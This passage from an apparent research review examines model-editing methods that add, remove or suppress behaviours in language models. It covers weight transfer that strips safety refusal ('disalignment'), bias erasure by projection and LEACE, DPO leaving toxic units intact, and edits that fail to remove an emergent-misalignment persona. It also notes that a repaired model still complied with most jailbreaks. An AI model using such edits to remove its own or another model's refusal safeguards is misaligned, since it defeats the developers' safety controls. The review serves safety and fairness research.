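LMS = 50 × ICAT/min(SS, 100 − SS).

The implied coherence score on StereoSet is 50 × 43.65/22.53, or about 96.9, for the biased model and 50 × 63.22/35.27, or about 89.6, for the edited one. These values are valid only if the researchers computed ICAT from the overall scores rather than averaging separate ICAT scores for each kind of bias. If so, coherence fell by about seven points while MMLU rose slightly. More than half of that fall reversed a gain from fine-tuning on similar items, but the edited model still ended about three points below the original, a loss that does not show up in SS or MMLU.

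Zhao and colleagues borrowed their evaluation from *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021), which found that one debiasing method improved GPT-2's stereotype score (SS) but made the model worse at language. The method, which projects gender out of the model's representations, reduced SS for gender from 62.7 to 56.1 and more than doubled perplexity, from 30.2 to 65.5.

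The size of the edit is also uncertain. The paper gives the transfer rate for bias removal as 0.023. Elsewhere it states these rates as proportions (0.00023, or 0.023%, for Hermes), so 0.023 would mean 2.3% of the weights, or nearly 200 million. That is about a hundred times the share copied into Hermes and ten times the largest share the paper describes as typical. Either the figure is a misprint or removing this bias took a far larger edit than adding refusal did.

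### How far the results extend

The seven main models have between 3 and 16 billion parameters, and all date from 2024. One, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Almost all of this variety comes from the disalignment tests. Both tests of adding safety used descendants of Llama 3 8B with the same donor, so there is no evidence yet that CNT can add safety to a Mistral or a DeepSeek model. The test on bias used a single model.

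The method also requires both models to have the same architecture. The owner of an unusual model may therefore find no donor, and the method cannot transfer safety training from a large model to a smaller one. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2026) transfers knowledge between models of different sizes by aligning their internal representations instead of copying weights. But it trains the receiving model layer by layer, so it loses the convenience of editing without training.

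MMLU was the only test of general ability for the additions and for bias removal, while disalignment was also tested on NQ-Open. Neither test requires a model to reason through a long problem or write more than a few words. They also don't cover what the recipients gained from their own fine-tuning, where a loss seems most likely. Every weight that CNT copies into Hermes overwrites part of what distinguishes Hermes from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and people choose Hermes for those differences. Testing Hermes on the tasks its developers trained it for would measure the loss more directly than a general exam.

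The safety gains also need harder tests. The refusal measurements used plain requests, and a model can refuse nearly all of those but still comply with most jailbreaks, as one of the repaired Dolphin models did. Further fine-tuning might also undo the addition, which matters because the owner of a model like Hermes is likely to keep adapting the model. For bias, the method still needs a test on a model that acquired a stereotype in ordinary pretraining, using a donor that measurably lacks it and scoring gender, race, religion and profession separately.

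## Whether an edit removes a behaviour or only suppresses it

Refusal rates and stereotype scores measure only a model's answers, so they cannot show whether an edit has erased what produces a behaviour or only stopped it from affecting the output. The difference matters because a suppressed behaviour may return after a little fine-tuning, an unusual prompt or another edit, whereas the model would have to relearn a removed one.

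Two tests can distinguish removal from suppression. A recovery test measures how many training examples or training steps, or how strong a push on the activations, it takes to bring the behaviour back. A detection test looks for traces of the behaviour inside the model. Both need a comparison with a similar model that never had the behaviour, since enough fine-tuning can teach a model almost anything. An edit has removed a behaviour if the behaviour is about as hard to restore as it is to produce in the comparison model, and if the edited model contains no more trace of it than the comparison model does. Otherwise the edit has suppressed the behaviour, at least in part.

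Neither probing the model nor trying to recover the behaviour can prove that an edit removed it. A probe may miss a behaviour that is still there, and a stronger attempt at recovery may succeed where a weaker one failed. Researchers who claim removal, like those who claim durability, need to state which attempts the model withstood.

### Two models that give the same answers

Suppose two models never write in rhyme. Model A's developers left every poem out of its training data. Model B's developers trained it on poems, then edited its weights so that it answers only in prose. The models give identical answers to 10,000 test questions, so any score based on those answers is the same for both. Someone then fine-tunes each model on rhyming replies. Model B starts to rhyme after 10 examples and model A after 5,000, so the edit to model B only suppressed its rhyming.

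Suppose the strength of a behaviour in the output is g × c, where c is the skill stored in the model and g is how much of that skill reaches the output. In model A both are 0, while in model B g is 0 and c is 5, so both models output zero. Raising g by 0.2 leaves model A's output at zero but raises model B's to 1. Fine-tuning follows slopes, and the slope of the output with respect to g is c, which is 0 in model A and 5 in model B.

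*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports an experiment with a reference model that had learned some unwanted material and an "oracle" model that had never been trained on it. The researchers trained the reference model to imitate the oracle until the KL divergence between their outputs approached zero. They trained a randomly initialised model to imitate the oracle in the same way. When they then fine-tuned all three on the unwanted material, the reference model learned it much faster than the other two, in both arithmetic and language. Its outputs had almost perfectly matched the oracle's before this fine-tuning, but its weights still held much of what it had originally learned.

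### Stereotypes that survive projection

The projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word embeddings leaves gender-neutral words with no component along the gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before the edit and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", excluding listed gendered words such as "mother". A clustering program sorted these words into two groups using only their vectors. The groups matched the words' original leanings 99.9% of the time before the edit and 92.5% afterwards, compared with about 50% by chance.

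The projection had changed how close words were to "he" and "she" but barely changed how close they were to one another. In two dimensions, with gender as the first coordinate, "nurse" might be (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" (−0.5, 0.7) and "engineer" (0.6, −0.8). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves second coordinates of 0.8, 0.7 and −0.8, so "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together and "engineer" is still far away. Gonen and Goldberg also counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

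Gonen and Goldberg also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.3% before the projection and 88.9% after. For a second embedding, whose developers had tried to confine gender to one coordinate during training, accuracy was 96.5%. They concluded that both methods mostly hide bias, because the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. A program that screens job applications could still learn to favour one group of stereotyped words and extend that preference to similar words.

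Some of the information they detected may not be bias. The most female-leaning words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", whose connection with women is not a stereotype, and even a fair embedding would place "nurse" near "caregiver" because the jobs are alike. Their results show that the embedding still contains gender information. Whether that causes unfairness depends on how a later program uses it. Chand and colleagues cite the study as a reason to suspect that debiasing is often superficial.

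### What concept erasure guarantees

One response was to project repeatedly. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar, Gonen, Goldberg and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to detect gender, projected out the direction it used, and repeated the process 35 times. But in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one well-chosen projection gave similar protection against linear classifiers and disturbed other words less. They doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler bias, because random projections did about as well once the linear protection was in place.

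Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced trial and error with a theorem. They prove that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible in the least-squares sense:

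r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall average, and W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps the part along which the groups' averages differ, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the method subtracts the result from x. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE where the activations already average zero and vary equally in every direction.

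This guarantee would not cover Gonen and Goldberg's classifier, because it was not linear. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every man, 1 for half of the women and −1 for the other half. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression learns nothing from it, but squaring the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear and could in principle do something similar. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information is impractical unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They also leave open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept non-linearly.

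The guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate the edit, since the averages may differ slightly on new text. And as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out, equal averages over a whole population can hide differences within its parts. Imagine 100 women, of whom 80 are nurses and 20 are engineers, and 100 men with the proportions reversed. After erasure, one coordinate has these averages:

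| | Nurses | Engineers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Men | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Women and men have the same overall average on the coordinate, so the erasure is perfect by LEACE's standard. But within each profession the men's average is three points higher, so anyone who knows a person's profession can still use the coordinate to guess their gender.

Suppose this gap were closed, so that women and men had the same average within each profession, n for nurses and e for engineers. The overall averages would then be 0.8n + 0.2e for women and 0.2n + 0.8e for men. These are equal only if n = e, in which case the coordinate no longer helps to tell nurses from engineers. He and colleagues prove the general result for any two associated yes-or-no labels. They also found that information about the erased attribute remained within groups in all four image models they tested on photographs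 of celebrities. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each group instead, so the overall averages can differ.

Similar leakage may explain a result in Belrose and colleagues' own tests. They erased gender from the vectors that BERT, an older language model, produced for short biographies. They then measured how much more reliably a classifier recognised the professions of one gender than those of the other. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, which undid almost two-thirds of the improvement. The gap compares women and men in the same profession, and their vectors can still differ within a profession even when the overall averages are equal. Later fine-tuning of an edited language model could have the same effect as refitting the classifier.

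Erasing a concept throughout a model can also make the model worse at predicting text. When Belrose and colleagues removed linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. Parts of speech are an extreme case, because a model can hardly write without them, but erasing other concepts that a model relies on would presumably also worsen its predictions.

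### Preference training that bypasses toxicity

A developer's own training can also suppress behaviour without removing it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made GPT-2 Medium less toxic using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They then compared the model's weights before and after.

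An MLP's output is a sum over its units,

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ·x)vᵢ,

where kᵢ determines which inputs activate a unit, vᵢ is what the unit then adds to the residual stream, and σ is close to zero for negative numbers. Lee and colleagues found units whose vᵢ made insults and swear words more likely. DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but these units hardly changed. Every part of the model that they compared, before and after training, had a cosine above 0.99.

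Training made many small changes in earlier layers, which together shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate the toxic units. If kᵢ·x was 2 before training and the shift lowers it by 2.5, it becomes −0.5 and the unit adds almost nothing, even though kᵢ and vᵢ are unchanged. To test whether the toxicity could be recovered, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic units easier to activate. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity did not rise.

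*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, revised part of this account after examining GPT-2 Medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. Setting the toxic units in each model before DPO to their activity after DPO reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP units. Slightly more than half of them contributed less to toxicity than before and the others contributed more, with a reduction overall.

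The change in these models still looks like suppression, though it is more widespread than Lee and colleagues first thought. Yang and colleagues also found that training barely changed the direction of the units' output vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the vectors before and after. Both studies examined only toxic continuations of prompts under one training method, so they don't show that all preference training works this way. Refusal in a modern chat model is a different behaviour, and developers train it with far more data.

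### Three edits that left a persona in place

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers about many others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In July 2026, the independent researcher Nadaf studied whether edits could remove this effect from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) first looks for the effect's source in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects. On average, the subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

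Adding this persona subspace to the activations of the original model, which had received no harmful fine-tuning, was enough to produce misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same size produced none. Nadaf calls the version of the subspace found at three particular layers "the carrier".

Nadaf then tried three edits on the weights after training. One was meant to remove the general disposition but keep the ability to portray a bad character on request. It reduced the ability at least as much as the disposition. Another subtracted the persona component from the weight change caused by fine-tuning. This component was only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not make the model less misaligned.

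The remaining edit projected the carrier out of matrices that write to the residual stream. To test whether misalignment could be recovered, Nadaf injected the carrier into the edited model's activations at increasing strength. Misalignment returned at the same strength as in the unedited model and rose about 21% faster as the strength increased. If the edit had removed the disposition, misalignment should have needed a stronger injection to return and should have risen more slowly. To test whether the carrier could still be detected, Nadaf extracted it again from the edited model and found that about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

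These results are good evidence that these edits failed, but weaker evidence that no edit could succeed. All three edits translated the carrier into weights in the same way, and the result overlapped with the direction of the misalignment little more than would be expected by chance. Fine-tuning had concentrated its changes in different weight directions, which Nadaf never edited after training. Injecting the persona subspace made even the original model misaligned, so the injection test partly measures a susceptibility that existed before the harmful fine-tuning.

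Intervening during fine-tuning worked much better than intervening afterwards. When Nadaf projected the carrier subspace out of the activations throughout training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Projecting out the carrier subspace only after training, while the model generated its answers, removed about 36% of the misalignment. This difference suggests that the misaligned disposition needs the subspace to form, but can later affect answers in other ways too.

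The successful projection also removed the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which was giving bad advice on one subject. Nadaf's measure of that skill fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The projection may therefore have prevented misalignment specifically, or it may have stopped the model from learning to play a bad character at all. A model fine-tuned on harmless material kept its skill in full under the same projection, but Nadaf does not count this as independent evidence because the skill measure comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result.

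The study has one author and tests one model with one method of fine-tuning. It measured the three edits by the probabilities the model assigned to prepared good and bad answers, and didn't check the answers the model wrote. Nadaf cites a separate group that tried projection during training on models of two other sizes and also found less misalignment. The same group found that steering a model away from the persona during training, instead of projecting the persona out, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

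### Restoring a deleted safety function

An edit that removes safety alignment may suppress refusal without erasing it. That would help someone who wants to repair the model, whereas suppression is a problem for a developer who wants to remove toxic text.

Some edits do destroy information. After the projection W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W, the original matrix is

W = W′ + v(vᵀW).

The lost part is one row of numbers, vᵀW, multiplied by the direction v. Suppose W has rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), and v is (1, 0). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 4), and it would be the same if the first row had been (7, −5). The missing row therefore can't be calculated from the edited matrix alone, though anyone who has the original file can copy it back.

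A model that loses those numbers does not necessarily lose the function. To refuse, a model needs to recognise a harmful request, connect that recognition to refusing, and word the refusal. If an edit breaks only the connection, a different set of numbers might restore it. Evidence from fine-tuned models suggests this is possible. They can still represent harmful requests as harmful after learning to accept them, and a rank-one edit restored many plain refusals in models trained to ignore safety. An edit that also damaged recognition would leave less to reconnect, and the owner would need a donor model or new safety training.

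Removing refusal by overwriting weights with another model's could leave even more of it intact. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the new weights only cancel refusal signals from elsewhere in the model. If so, later fine-tuning might disrupt this cancellation and bring some refusals back.

The experiments on toxicity, stereotypes and personas concern behaviour that researchers wanted to eliminate, so they apply to refusal only by analogy. A direct test would compare a disaligned model with one that had the same instruction tuning but no safety training. Researchers would train both on the same refusals and count how many examples each needs before it refuses 90% of new harmful requests. If the disaligned model needs 20 examples and the other needs 500, the edit mostly suppressed refusal. If both need about 500, the edit removed it. The test should also include jailbreaks and harmless requests.

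Even this comparison would be imperfect. Pretraining text contains many examples of people declining to help, and newer collections probably include refusals written by chatbots, so a model without safety training may already have learned something about refusing. It could then learn to refuse almost as quickly as the disaligned model, which would make suppression look like removal.
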